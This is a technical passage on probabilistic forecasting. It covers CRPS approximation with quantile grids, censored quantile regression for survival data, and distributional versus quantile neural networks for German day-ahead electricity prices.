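Doubling the average pinball loss over a grid approximates the CRPS, which takes in all levels from 0 to 1. For a standard normal outcome and a perfect forecast, the expected CRPS is 1/√π, or 0.564. The normal density gives the expected loss at each level, which makes it easy to check how close a grid comes:

| Grid | Number of levels | Twice the average pinball loss |
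|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | 9 | 0.617 |
| 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95 | 19 | 0.591 |
| 0.025, 0.050, ..., 0.975 | 39 | 0.578 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 5 | 0.578 |
| 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 | 10 | 0.568 |
| All levels (exact CRPS) | – | 0.564 |

The nine deciles overstate the CRPS because they leave out the tails. Each decile represents the levels within 0.05 of its own, so together they cover only levels 0.05 to 0.95. The expected loss falls to zero at levels 0 and 1, so omitting the tails raises the average.

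A midpoint grid avoids this. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal parts and takes the middle of each, (k − 0.5)/K, so an equal-weight average counts every part of the distribution once. Five midpoints come as close to the exact value as 39 evenly spaced levels starting at 0.025. Their average is still slightly too high because the loss curve bends downwards, so the loss at each midpoint is slightly above the average loss in that part. A forecaster who already has deciles can divide the sum of the nine losses by 10 instead of 9. This accounts for the zero loss at the two ends and gives 0.556, which is slightly too low.

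These differences hardly affect the training of a flexible network with plenty of data, because each output's best value doesn't depend on the weights of the other levels. They do affect reported scores. The same perfect forecast scores about 9% worse on deciles than on ten midpoints, so CRPS values from different grids are not comparable. *Probabilistic Pretraining for Neural Regression* (Oreshkin, Tavker and Efimov, 2025) scores its forecasts at 200 levels drawn at random. For the standard normal forecast, the score would vary between sets of 200 levels with a standard deviation of 0.016, four times the error of ten midpoints. Using the same random levels for every model makes comparisons more reliable.

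### Patients who leave before the event

In a study of survival after cancer treatment, some patients are still alive when the study ends, and others move away or withdraw. If a patient leaves after 30 months, researchers know only that she survived longer than that. Statisticians call this right censoring. Excluding censored patients biases forecasts downwards, because patients who survive longer are more likely to be censored. Treating 30 months as the time of death also biases forecasts downwards.

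Pearce, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Censored Quantile Regression Neural Networks for Distribution-Free Survival Analysis*, trained a network with a quantile head on data of this kind. They assume that, among patients with the same inputs, the time of leaving is unrelated to the survival time. Their loss comes from a method that Stephen Portnoy proposed for linear models in 2003. A patient who dies during the study contributes the ordinary pinball loss. A censored patient counts as two partial observations, one at the time of leaving and one at a stand-in value later than any time in the data. At level τ, the first has weight

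w = (τ − q) / (1 − q)

and the second has weight 1 − w. Here q is the level at which the patient left, meaning the probability that someone with her inputs dies by that time.

The weight w is the probability that this patient, having survived until she left, will die before the τ-quantile. Among similar patients, a share 1 − q outlive the time of leaving, and a share τ − q die between that time and the τ-quantile, so w = (τ − q)/(1 − q). Her exact time of death isn't needed, because the gradient of the pinball loss depends only on whether the outcome lies above or below the output.

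The value of q depends on quantiles that the network has not yet learned, so the algorithm re-estimates it in every training step. It compares the time of leaving with the network's current outputs for that patient and takes the level of the nearest output as q.

Suppose a patient left the study after 30 months, and the network's current outputs for her at levels 0.1 to 0.9 are 8, 14, 21, 29, 40, 52, 68, 90 and 125 months. The output nearest to 30 is 29, at level 0.4, so q is 0.4.

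| Level τ | Output (months) | Weight at 30 months | Weight at the stand-in | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 29 | 0 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| 0.7 | 68 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | 125 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.07 |

At level 0.7, the half at 30 months pushes the output down with strength 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15, and the half at the stand-in pushes it up with strength 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35. The gradient is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, so the training step raises the output. If she had died at 30 months, the gradient would have been +0.30. At levels below 0.4, both partial observations lie above the output, so the gradient is −τ regardless of how the weight is split.

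These upward pulls offset the downward pushes from the deaths of similar patients. For example, a group of patients might have the same inputs and all leave the study at 30 months if they live that long. If a share of 0.4 die first, they push the 0.7 output down with a total strength of 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.12. The other 0.6 leave and pull it up with a total strength of 0.6 · 0.20 = 0.12. On average, this group has no effect on the 0.7-quantile wherever the output lies between 30 months and the stand-in. Only patients with longer follow-up can determine it, so censoring shrinks the effective sample most at the upper levels.

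An early error in q tends to correct itself. If the outputs are too high, the time of leaving matches a level that is too low, say 0.3 instead of 0.4. The weight at 30 months for level 0.7 then rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and the upward pull shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13, so the output can fall. Pearce and colleagues identified this property, although a sign error in their proof reverses the directions. They did not prove that training reaches the correct quantiles.

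### The stand-in value and the top of the grid

As long as the outputs stay below the stand-in, its exact value makes no difference. With heavy censoring, however, there may be no late deaths to hold the upper outputs down, and they drift towards it. Pearce and colleagues tried different stand-ins on simulated data and measured the squared error against the true quantiles, added up over levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The columns give the stand-in as a multiple of the longest time in the training data:

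| Survival times | Share censored | 1.2 times | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25% | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Normal | 80% | 0.579 | 6.20 | 591 | 57,422 |
| Log-normal | 75% | 2.42 | 2.17 | 1.03 | 19.8 |

They chose a multiple of 1.2 as a reasonable default. For the two heavily censored data sets, the best multiple differs widely, and a forecaster couldn't find it on real data by comparing predictions with the true quantiles, because those are unknown. A safer response is to leave out levels that few patients were followed long enough to reach.

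A distributional head needs no stand-in for a censored survival time. If F is the predicted distribution, a patient who leaves the study at time c contributes the probability of surviving past c, 1 − F(c), to the likelihood. The assumed shape of F then determines the missing upper tail. When half of the survival times were censored and the true distribution was log-normal, a log-normal head had a squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.137 for the quantile network. On normally distributed data with 80% censoring, the log-normal head's error was 5,569, compared with 0.58 for the quantile network.

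### Nine, 19 or 39 levels

In this algorithm, a finer grid also makes q more precise. A patient who leaves after 34 months gets the same q of 0.4 as one who leaves after 30, although interpolating between the outputs of 29 and 40 months would give 0.445. The rule also cannot assign a q below the lowest level. A patient who leaves on the first day should have no influence on any quantile, but she pulls the median up with a strength of 0.056 when the lowest level is 0.1, and 0.013 when there are 39 levels starting at 0.025.

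Extra levels also add few weights to a joint network. The networks of Pearce and colleagues had two hidden layers of 100 units, so each level added only 101 weights to the more than 10,000 shared ones. Finer grids might therefore help more here than in a problem without censoring.

Pearce and colleagues found that training more quantile levels brought slight gains. They compared 9, 19 and 39 levels on six simulated data sets with one input and between 100 and 12,800 training observations, repeating each run 100 times. Every run had the same number of training steps. On three data sets, finer grids reduced the error significantly, and more so in larger samples. On two others, the benefit was small, and a finer grid was slightly harmful when there were very few observations. On the last, the 39-level grid was slightly worse at every sample size. Some of the gains appeared only above 5,000 observations.

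Estimating q by interpolation instead of taking the nearest level made no significant difference, probably because the rounding errors of different patients partly cancel. Adding a crossing penalty or building the quantiles from positive increments didn't significantly change performance either.

### One network or one per level

Portnoy's original algorithm fits a new model at each level of the grid, from lowest to highest. Once a fitted quantile passes a patient's time of leaving, the algorithm records the previous level as that patient's q and uses it for all higher levels. Pearce and colleagues adapted this to neural networks, with one network per level, and compared it with their joint network on 14 simulated data sets. The joint network trained 12 to 15 times faster with nine levels and about 30 to 34 times faster with 19.

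Over 200 runs on each of the 14 data sets, the joint network had a significantly lower error on eight and the separate networks did on three. The share of censored patients explains much of this pattern. Ten data sets had at most half of their patients censored, and the joint network was significantly better on eight of them, with no significant difference on the other two. On the four with more censoring, the separate networks were significantly better on three, and there was no significant difference on the fourth.

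The stand-in may be the reason, because when the upper outputs of a joint network drift towards it, they also change the layers that the lower outputs use. A separate network for level 0.9 can fail without affecting the median. But when Pearce and colleagues used only five levels on seven medical data sets, the joint network was better calibrated on all seven, including three with more than half of the patients censored. Since the two algorithms also estimate q differently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing layers.

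### Survival networks in 2026

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, tested joint training on smaller samples. Their three networks use positive increments to output quantiles of the logarithm of survival time at levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They handle censoring with inverse-probability weights instead of a stand-in. The loss leaves out censored patients and weights each observed death by the inverse of the probability that a patient would still be under observation at that time. If that probability is one half at 60 months, a death at 60 months counts twice. The weighting requires the time of leaving to be unrelated to the inputs as well as to survival time, which is a stricter assumption than that of Pearce and colleagues.

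The simulations had ten inputs and covered 27 settings, which combined three distributions (normal, gamma and Weibull), three censoring rates (25%, 50% and 75%) and three sample sizes (150, 750 and 1,500). Huang and colleagues split each sample equally into training, validation and test sets, so the smallest training sets had 50 patients. They compared their networks with DeepQuantreg, an earlier method that uses the same weights but trains a separate network for each level.

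The best joint network had a lower pinball loss than the separate networks in 26 of the 27 settings. The exception was the gamma distribution with 150 patients and 75% censoring. With Weibull survival times, 150 patients and 25% censoring, the loss was 0.230 for the joint network and 0.342 for the separate networks. With 1,500 patients and 75% censoring, it was 0.117 and 0.321. The separate networks produced at least one quantile crossing for 34% of the test patients on average. In eight of the nine settings with normally distributed times, a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest loss by a small margin.

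The networks in this comparison differ in design as well as in joint training, although Huang and colleagues say that it isolates the effect of joint training. DeepQuantreg uses a plain network with two hidden layers. Two of the joint networks use attention, which lets the contribution of each input depend on the others, and the third learns a separate curve for each connection between units. The joint network of Pearce and colleagues has a plain design. In the same study, it had a higher loss than the separate networks on five of six medical data sets, though the two were almost tied on one of the five, so joint training alone doesn't explain the advantage.

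One of the six medical data sets is a random subset of 500 patients from a breast cancer study of 2,232. The loss of the separate networks rose from 0.206 on the full study to 0.220 on the subset, while the losses of the joint networks rose by between 0.004 and 0.007. The smallest data set, NKI70, has 144 patients and 67% censoring, which leaves about 31 deaths for training. On this data set, the separate networks' 80% intervals covered 62.5% of outcomes on average, and those of the joint networks covered between 69% and 80.5%. These averages are uncertain because each test set contained only about ten deaths, and the standard deviation of coverage across random splits was more than 20 percentage points.

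More levels did not help on real data either. Huang and colleagues retrained their networks with 11 and 19 levels on METABRIC, a data set of 1,904 breast cancer patients, and compared the loss at the original five levels. The best network's loss was 0.215 with five levels, 0.226 with 11 and 0.223 with 19. These differences were smaller than the variation between random splits, which was about 0.02. They used the training settings they had chosen for five levels throughout, which may have favoured the five-level networks.

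### Levels that the follow-up cannot reach

Models trained with inverse-probability weights estimate quantiles only among deaths that occur within the longest follow-up, because later deaths are never observed and so cannot be weighted. This changes the meaning of every level. If 30% of patients die within that period, the output for level 0.5 is the 0.15-quantile of survival time.

This probably happened in FLCHAIN, a study of 7,874 adults from a Minnesota county, 72% of whom had censored survival times. One of the networks predicted a median survival of 3,221 days, less than nine years, for a 50-year-old woman. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory by assuming that every possible survival time has some chance of being observed. They also acknowledge that their training method biases predicted survival times downward.

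The problem does not show up in their coverage scores, which use the same weights. If 30% of patients die during follow-up, those deaths fall at true levels between 0 and 0.3. An ideal 80% interval, from level 0.1 to 0.9, contains about two thirds of them, so its coverage would appear too low. On FLCHAIN, six of the older methods scored between 69% and 71%, which Huang and colleagues interpret as under-coverage. The joint networks scored between 79.5% and 83%, but this doesn't mean their intervals were correct for survival time as a whole. The comparison with DeepQuantreg is less affected, because both methods train with the same weights.

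### Drawing levels at random

A forecaster can avoid choosing a grid of levels by making the level an input, as in Cannon's network, and drawing a new random level for each observation in every training step. Dabney and colleagues introduced implicit quantile networks of this kind for reinforcement learning in 2018, and Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz applied random levels to regression in 2019. If the levels are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected training loss is half the CRPS. Oreshkin and colleagues prove that only the true conditional distribution minimises this loss.

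In a small sample, training at random quantile levels gives the network few examples of extreme outcomes paired with extreme levels. Suppose training passes 100 times through 500 observations. About five outcomes lie above their true 0.99-quantile, and each is paired with a level above 0.98 only about twice, which makes about ten such pairs in all of training. A fixed grid that includes 0.99 would produce 500. Training for longer produces more pairs but also gives the network more time to overfit. Drawing several levels per observation in each step also produces more pairs, and it takes less computation if the network processes the ordinary inputs once and adds the level only in its later layers, as the network of Oreshkin and colleagues does. Random levels don't prevent quantile crossings on their own.

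Extra levels require more computation with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Oreshkin and colleagues report that XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, took about 30 minutes to train for three levels and that training time grew in proportion to the number of levels. At that rate, 19 levels would take more than three hours. LightGBM, another such program, needed a separate model for each level.

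Across 101 data sets, with one model per data set, the random-level network had an average CRPS of 0.267, compared with 0.315 for the best boosted trees. The network's 95% intervals covered 94.9% of outcomes, while the three tree programs' intervals covered between 90.8% and 92.7%. Random levels may not explain these differences, because a neural network differs from boosted trees in many other ways. Pretraining on other data sets helped most when data were scarce. On 21 new data sets, it reduced the network's CRPS from 0.488 to 0.427 with only 5% of the training rows, and from 0.351 to 0.334 with all of them.

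### Values between and beyond the levels

A network with a fixed grid needs a rule for the levels in between, usually linear interpolation. Oreshkin and colleagues applied this rule to XGBoost and CatBoost, a third tree program. For the patient who left after 30 months, the outputs at levels 0.7 and 0.8 were 68 and 90 months, so the interpolated 0.75-quantile is 79 months. This treats all times between the two quantiles as equally likely. The interpolated values are in order if the grid values are.

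In small samples, the error from interpolation is usually minor. For a standard normal outcome, interpolating between levels 0.8 and 0.9 gives a 0.85-quantile of 1.062, compared with the true value of 1.036. With 100 observations and no inputs, the standard error of a directly fitted 0.85-quantile is 0.153, six times the interpolation error. The two errors are equal at about 3,700 observations. With inputs, the fitted quantiles are less precise, so a coarse grid remains adequate for even larger samples.

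Wide gaps near the ends of the grid cause larger errors. For a standard normal outcome, linear interpolation between levels 0.9 and 0.99 puts the 0.95-quantile at 1.86 instead of 1.64, so 96.9% of outcomes fall below it instead of 95%. Interpolating against z(τ), the standard normal quantile at level τ, instead of τ itself removes this error for normal outcomes and often reduces it for others with thin tails.

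The forecaster has to assume a shape for the tail beyond the last level. If the grid ends at 0.9, reusing its last value as the 0.99-quantile gives 90% coverage. For a standard normal outcome, extending the straight line through the values at levels 0.8 and 0.9 gives 1.68, which covers 95.3%. The true 0.99-quantile is 2.33. Adding 0.99 to the grid replaces this assumption with an estimate, but in a small sample that estimate depends on the few largest observations.

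## German electricity prices: four distribution parameters or 99 quantiles

A noon auction sets the price of electricity in Germany for each hour of the next day, so traders and power companies need 24 forecasts based on what they know that morning. Prices can spike when power is scarce and fall below zero when wind and sunshine are plentiful, so the distribution around a point forecast is often wide and lopsided. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022) compares forecasts of this distribution from a network that outputs the distribution's parameters with forecasts from separate quantile regressions built on point forecasts.

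Each hour of the day yields only one price per day, so even a long history is a small sample. The networks train on the latest 1,456 days, almost four years. Their inputs are the hourly prices of four earlier days, forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, fuel and carbon prices, and the weekday. There are more than 220 inputs in total, so the dimension ratio (inputs divided by training days) is about 0.15, although tuning can drop whole groups of inputs.

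### Four parameters for each hour

A normal distribution has no parameter for skewness or heavy tails. Marcjasz and colleagues therefore also use Johnson's SU distribution, a four-parameter family from 1949. It stretches a normal distribution with the hyperbolic sine, sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, which is close to x near zero and grows exponentially further out. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, give its τ-quantile as

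ξ + λ · sinh((z(τ) − γ) / δ)

where z(τ) is the standard normal quantile, as in a Gaussian head. The location ξ shifts the distribution, and the scale λ widens it. The parameter γ controls skewness, and a positive value makes the lower tail longer. The parameter δ controls tail weight: a small value gives heavy tails, and a large one gives an almost normal distribution. Since λ and δ are positive, the quantiles can't cross.

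The table shows quantiles in euros per megawatt-hour for ξ = 40, λ = 10 and δ = 1.5. The normal distribution in the first row has the same 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles as the symmetric Johnson's SU distribution.

| Distribution | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.5 | 30.4 | 40.0 | 49.6 | 57.5 |
| Johnson's SU, γ = 0 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 40.0 | 49.6 | 62.5 |
| Johnson's SU, γ = 0.5 | 7.9 | 25.1 | 36.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

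The network has two hidden layers, and its last layer outputs 96 numbers, four for each hour. (Marcjasz and colleagues use an equivalent set of four parameters.) A second version outputs the two parameters of a normal distribution for each hour. Both versions minimise the negative log-likelihood, stop training when the loss on a random 20% of the days no longer improves, and train again every day on the latest data. Every training price influences all four parameters, so the predicted 0.99-quantile does not depend only on the few highest prices.

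### Ninety-nine regressions on 182 days

The rival method, quantile regression averaging, turns point forecasts into quantiles:

1. Several models each produce a point forecast of the price for every hour.
2. For each hour and each of the 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, a linear quantile regression takes these forecasts as inputs and the actual price as the outcome.
3. The regressions use the latest 182 days, for which the models made their forecasts in advance.

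Marcjasz and colleagues applied this to four networks that output a single price, and separately to four linear models with training windows between 56 and 1,456 days. They also tried a simpler variant whose only input is the average of the four forecasts.

A 182-day window contains on average only 1.8 prices above the true 0.99-quantile and 1.8 below the true 0.01-quantile. Each regression has five coefficients, one for each of the four forecasts and an intercept. By Koenker's rule, the fitted 0.99-quantile passes exactly through five of the 182 prices and leaves at most one above it. The five or six days that determine this fit can change whenever the window moves.

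In *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, Uniejewski (2024) measured the coverage of 90% intervals built from five point forecasts over 2,377 days in Germany and Spain. The intervals covered 84.1% of German prices and 84.0% of Spanish ones. With the average forecast as the only input, they covered 85.5% and 85.9%.

Bai and colleagues' formula for coefficient errors predicts 87.5% coverage with five inputs and 89.5% with one. This two-point gain is close to the actual gains of 1.4 and 1.9 points, but the formula leaves about four points of the shortfall in coverage unexplained even with one input. Uniejewski's simplest benchmark, which adds quantiles of past errors to the average forecast, also covered only 87% of prices. Changes in the market are a likely reason, because the test period includes the pandemic and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and past errors understate the size of new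 ones whenever volatility rises.

Uniejewski's remedy is the kind of smoothing that Luo and colleagues later applied to deep networks. It uses a normal distribution whose standard deviation, for 182 days, is about 0.37 times that of the errors. For normal errors, this widens every interval by about 7%, which should raise coverage from 84% to between 86% and 87%. The measured coverage rose to 86.7% in Germany and 87.0% in Spain. The best smoothed variant reached 88.1% and 88.6%, but its pinball loss was less than 0.1% lower than without smoothing. Smoothing here mainly widens the intervals, which partly offsets errors from other causes.

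### Scores and coverage over 554 days

Marcjasz and colleagues tested the forecasts on 554 days, from June 2019 to December 2020. They report the average pinball loss over the 99 levels as the CRPS, but Lipiecki and Weron point out that the true CRPS is twice as large.

The table also gives results of the Kupiec test, which checks whether an interval's coverage is compatible with its nominal level. With 554 days, a 90% interval passes if it covers roughly 87.5% to 92.5% of the prices. Correct intervals would pass in about 23 of the 24 hours on average.

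| Forecast | "CRPS" (average pinball loss) | Hours passing, 50% interval | Hours passing, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's SU networks, quantiles averaged | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |
| Johnson's SU networks, probabilities averaged | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Normal networks, quantiles averaged | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Normal networks, probabilities averaged | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Point networks with quantile regression | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
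| Linear models with quantile regression | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Past price plus past errors | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |

The Johnson's SU networks with averaged quantiles had a loss 7% lower than that of the point networks with quantile regression, and they beat every other forecast by a statistically significant margin. About half of the 7% reduction came from predicting a distribution directly, since the networks that predicted a normal distribution also beat quantile regression. The other half came from the two extra parameters of Johnson's SU distribution.

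The ranking by coverage is quite different. The worst forecast, which repeats the price from a day or a week earlier and adds randomly drawn past errors, has the best coverage. It has no coefficients to estimate, so it avoids the errors that make fitted quantiles cover too little, but its intervals are far too wide to be useful. Among the networks, the normal version with averaged quantiles passed the 90% test in 20 hours, while the Johnson's SU version had a lower loss but passed in only 13. A pass count also doesn't measure how badly a forecast fails in the remaining hours.

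The published version, *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2023), added a trading simulation. In it, trading on the distributional network's forecasts earned 8% more per transaction than trading on the benchmarks' forecasts.

### Tuning runs that disagree

Before training, a forecaster must choose settings such as layer width, learning rate and groups of inputs. Marcjasz and colleagues automated this choice with a search that scored 2,048 combinations on the last 364 days before the test period. They ran the search four times for each type of network.

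The best combinations from different searches had losses within 2% of each other on those 364 days, but their losses differed by up to 10% on the test days. Their settings also differed widely. One Johnson's SU network had hidden layers of 565 and 962 units, with more than 540,000 weights connecting them, while another had layers of 940 and 58 units and about a tenth as many weights.

Part of this is probably due to selecting settings that scored well by luck. If 2,048 combinations were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best score would be about 3.4 standard deviations below the average. A long search on one year of data therefore finds settings that suit that year, and different searches find different settings. Similar scores in the tuning year are not evidence that the networks will perform similarly afterwards.

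This variation is larger than the 7% advantage of the Johnson's SU networks over quantile regression. The individual distributional networks generally had higher losses than the point networks with quantile regression, which already combine four networks, and had lower losses only after averaging. Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, re-ran the method for the same period and found the same, with a loss of 1.443 for a single Johnson's SU network and 1.329 for the average of four.

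### Two ways to average distributions

Suppose one network predicts a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 5, and another predicts mean 50 with the same standard deviation.

Vertical averaging takes the mean of the two probabilities at each price. The result is a mixture with two humps, around 30 and 50, and little probability near 40. Its 90% interval runs from 23.6 to 56.4. Horizontal averaging takes the mean of the two prices at each quantile level. For example, the 0.05-quantiles are 21.8 and 41.8, so their average is 31.8. The result is a single normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 5. Its 90% interval runs from 31.8 to 48.2, half as wide as the mixture's.

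Whether the mixture or the horizontal average is better depends on why the networks disagree. If each network is right half the time and nobody knows when, the mixture is correct, and the horizontal average's prediction interval covers only 36% of outcomes. If the true mean is 40 and the networks err in opposite directions, the horizontal average is correct, and the mixture's interval covers 99.9% of outcomes.

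Networks that train on the same data and differ only in their settings are closer to the second case. The coverage tests are consistent with this. Vertical averages passed the 90% test in four and six hours, and horizontal averages in 13 and 20. Marcjasz and colleagues do not say whether the vertical averages covered too much or too little, but intervals that were too wide would explain the result. The two methods had almost identical losses, so comparing only those would have missed the difference in coverage.

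Averaging the networks' quantiles or their probabilities protects against a bad network. The pinball loss is convex, so the loss of an averaged quantile is never higher than the average of the networks' separate losses. The CRPS has the same property for averaged probabilities. Lipiecki and Weron instead use the median of the four networks' values at each level, so one extreme forecast has little effect.

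Combining networks of different designs may work even better. Hanus and Baruník built a network that outputs the probability that the price will be below each of 31 thresholds, without assuming a named distribution. In 2021, a single network of this kind and a single Johnson's SU network each had a loss of 5.80, but averaging their forecasts gave a loss of 4.78. The paper describes these single runs as the best of four in one place and as representative in another, so part of the gain may come from choosing the runs in hindsight.

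### A stronger linear model

Hanus and Baruník also tested a linear quantile regression with a better fitting procedure and the average forecast as its only input. The table compares its average pinball loss with that of four averaged Johnson's SU networks, both over all 99 levels and over the 20 outermost (0.01 to 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.99).

| Period | Linear, all levels | Johnson's SU, all levels | Linear, outer levels | Johnson's SU, outer levels |
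|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to 2020 | 1.352 | 1.329 | 0.603 | 0.535 |
| 2021 | 4.189 | 5.691 | 1.819 | 2.495 |
| 2022 | 10.651 | 13.521 | 4.579 | 5.979 |
| 2023 | 4.422 | 5.260 | 1.949 | 2.326 |

In the original test period, the networks' advantage shrank from 17% to less than 2%, so most of it came from a weak linear benchmark. At the outer quantile levels, the Johnson's SU networks were still 11% better. This fits the argument that assuming a named distribution helps most where direct estimation has the fewest data, since only two observations lie beyond each extreme quantile.

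From 2021 on, gas prices and the war pushed electricity prices far outside their earlier range, and the linear model forecast the outer quantiles better too. It could adapt faster than the network, which trains on four years of data, because it used shorter windows (56 and 84 days for some of the point forecasts and 182 days for the quantiles). But Hanus and Baruník kept the network settings that Marcjasz and colleagues had chosen on data up to 2018. Lipiecki and Weron chose new settings every year, and their Johnson's SU networks had a CRPS of 10.70 in Germany from 2021 to 2025, against 12.23 for a linear model. Their linear benchmark used conformal prediction instead of quantile regression, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the new settings.

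### From parameters back to quantiles

Quantile regression averaging fits a separate linear model for each quantile level, so its results don't show how well a neural network that outputs quantiles would perform. In *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models*, Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino (2025) compared the two kinds of network directly. They trained one network to output the four parameters of a Johnson's SU distribution and a similar one to output all 99 quantiles for each hour, and tested both on prices from October 2023 to September 2024.

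Each network also has an interpretable version, an additive model. Every input first passes on its own through a small shared network, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the results. A user can plot how each input, such as the wind forecast, changes the 0.95-quantile. An earlier additive model produced Johnson's SU parameters, and the new one produces quantiles.

| Model | Germany: average pinball loss | Germany: coverage of 90% interval | Belgium: average pinball loss | Belgium: coverage of 90% interval |
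|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's SU network | 3.809 | 91.4% | 4.847 | 89.0% |
| Quantile network | 3.858 | 83.1% | 4.863 | 84.4% |
| Additive, Johnson's SU | 3.728 | 91.3% | 4.644 | 87.9% |
| Additive, quantiles | 3.789 | 91.1% | 4.653 | 88.9% |

The losses of the two full networks differ by about 1% or less, but the quantile network's intervals are clearly too narrow. Its nominal 50% intervals covered only about 41% of prices in both countries. Brusaferri and colleagues suspect overfitting. The additive quantile model supports this explanation, because it cannot fit interactions between inputs and outputs the same 99 quantiles with good coverage. A quantile head can therefore have good coverage, but with a few years of daily data it seems to need a more restricted network.

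Both Johnson's SU models sometimes predicted enormous tails, mostly when prices were near zero or negative. The quantile models did not, an advantage that the table does not show. In the quantile formula, a moderate error in one parameter has little effect near the centre but an exponential effect in the tail, which can produce such spikes. In the symmetric example above, halving δ from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the 0.75-quantile from 44.6 to 50.3, but the 0.99-quantile from 62.5 to 151.

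Fixing the shape parameters instead of predicting them is not a good solution. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) compared a version of Johnson's SU distribution in which all four parameters depend on the inputs with one in which the two shape parameters are fixed. The full version forecast the 0.99-quantile best. The version with fixed shape parameters came second on that quantile but forecast central prices poorly.

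### The Johnson's SU network against pretrained models

In September 2026, Lipiecki and Weron compared the Johnson's SU network with nine pretrained models, which forecast a new series without further training. The test covered Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. Three versions of TabPFN, a model pretrained only on synthetic tables, were significantly more accurate than the Johnson's SU network in all three countries. TabPFN outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of price ranges, instead of using a named distribution or a grid of quantile levels.

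Pretrained models with a quantile head generally did less well than the Johnson's SU network. Chronos-2, which outputs 21 quantile levels, had a slightly lower CRPS in Poland (10.74 against 10.96) but a higher one in Germany and Spain. TimesFM-2.5, which outputs nine levels, was less accurate in every country.

Lipiecki and Weron also simulated a trader with a one-megawatt-hour battery who buys in a cheap hour and sells in an expensive one. Without price limits, the orders always go through. In the strictest version, the trader pays at most the predicted 0.75-quantile and accepts no less than the predicted 0.25-quantile, and if either limit is not met, neither order goes through. The table gives total profits in euros over five years.

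| Country | CRPS, Johnson's SU | CRPS, TabPFN-3 | No limits, Johnson's SU | No limits, TabPFN-3 | Strict limits, Johnson's SU | Strict limits, TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.70 | 9.15 | 130,434 | 131,919 | 86,123 | 80,768 |
| Poland | 10.96 | 9.61 | 104,132 | 106,685 | 73,731 | 69,392 |
| Spain | 9.30 | 8.15 | 63,183 | 64,261 | 46,714 | 39,610 |

When trading without limits, a 12% to 14% lower CRPS raised profits by only 1% to 2%, because that strategy depends only on picking the right pair of hours. With strict limits, trading on the Johnson's SU network's forecasts earned more in every country than trading on those of any of the nine pretrained models. Lipiecki and Weron conclude that the Johnson's SU network suits cautious traders better.

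The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Every model's profits were much lower with strict limits than without them, and wider central intervals loosen the limits, so more trades go through. Higher profits under strict limits may therefore reflect wider intervals rather than more accurate ones. Lipiecki and Weron note that these profits are not a proper score, so forecasting the true distribution need not yield the highest profit.

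### When the wrong shape helps

Fitting a named distribution reduces the random error in an estimate of an extreme quantile, but adds a fixed error if the distribution's shape is wrong. Suppose prices follow the symmetric Johnson's SU distribution above, with a true 0.99-quantile of 62.5, and the forecast uses no inputs. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance has a 0.99-quantile of 59.7, which is 2.8 too low regardless of how much data there is. Estimating the quantile directly avoids this fixed error, but with 182 days of data the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5.

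The typical error of the normal fit, including random error in the mean and variance, is about 3.4 with 182 days of data and 2.9 with 1,456. The typical error of the direct estimate falls from 4.5 to 1.6 over the same range. The normal fit is therefore more accurate up to about 400 days, even though it assumes the wrong distribution. These figures rely on large-sample formulas, which are rough when so few prices lie beyond the quantile.

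*Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (Mayer, Baran and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. Its networks forecast the output of seven Hungarian solar plants every 15 minutes and were trained on four years of data, about 70,000 daytime observations per plant. The distributional head used a normal distribution cut off at zero and at full capacity. Its CRPS was 18.58% of the mean output, compared with 18.18% for a quantile network.

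The normal head gave sharper forecasts, but its probabilities matched the observed frequencies less well. On mornings with a clear-sky forecast, it predicted very narrow intervals, while the quantile network gave some probability to unexpected cloud. Mayer and colleagues suggest that named distributions may do better with less training data, but they did not train both kinds of network on shorter records to test this.

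An assumed distribution shape can also fit so badly that even a small sample doesn't justify using it. *Heads, Not Backbones* (He and Zhang, 2026) compared three heads on financial series: a normal distribution, a mixture of four normal distributions, and a point forecast with normal errors of constant size added afterwards. On monthly US stock returns since 1871, with 916 months in the first training set, the normal head's CRPS was 1.2% better than that of a baseline point forecast, and the mixture's was 3.6% better. On the daily VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility that occasionally jumps to several times its usual level, the mixture was 3.8% better than the baseline, but the normal head was 24.4% worse.

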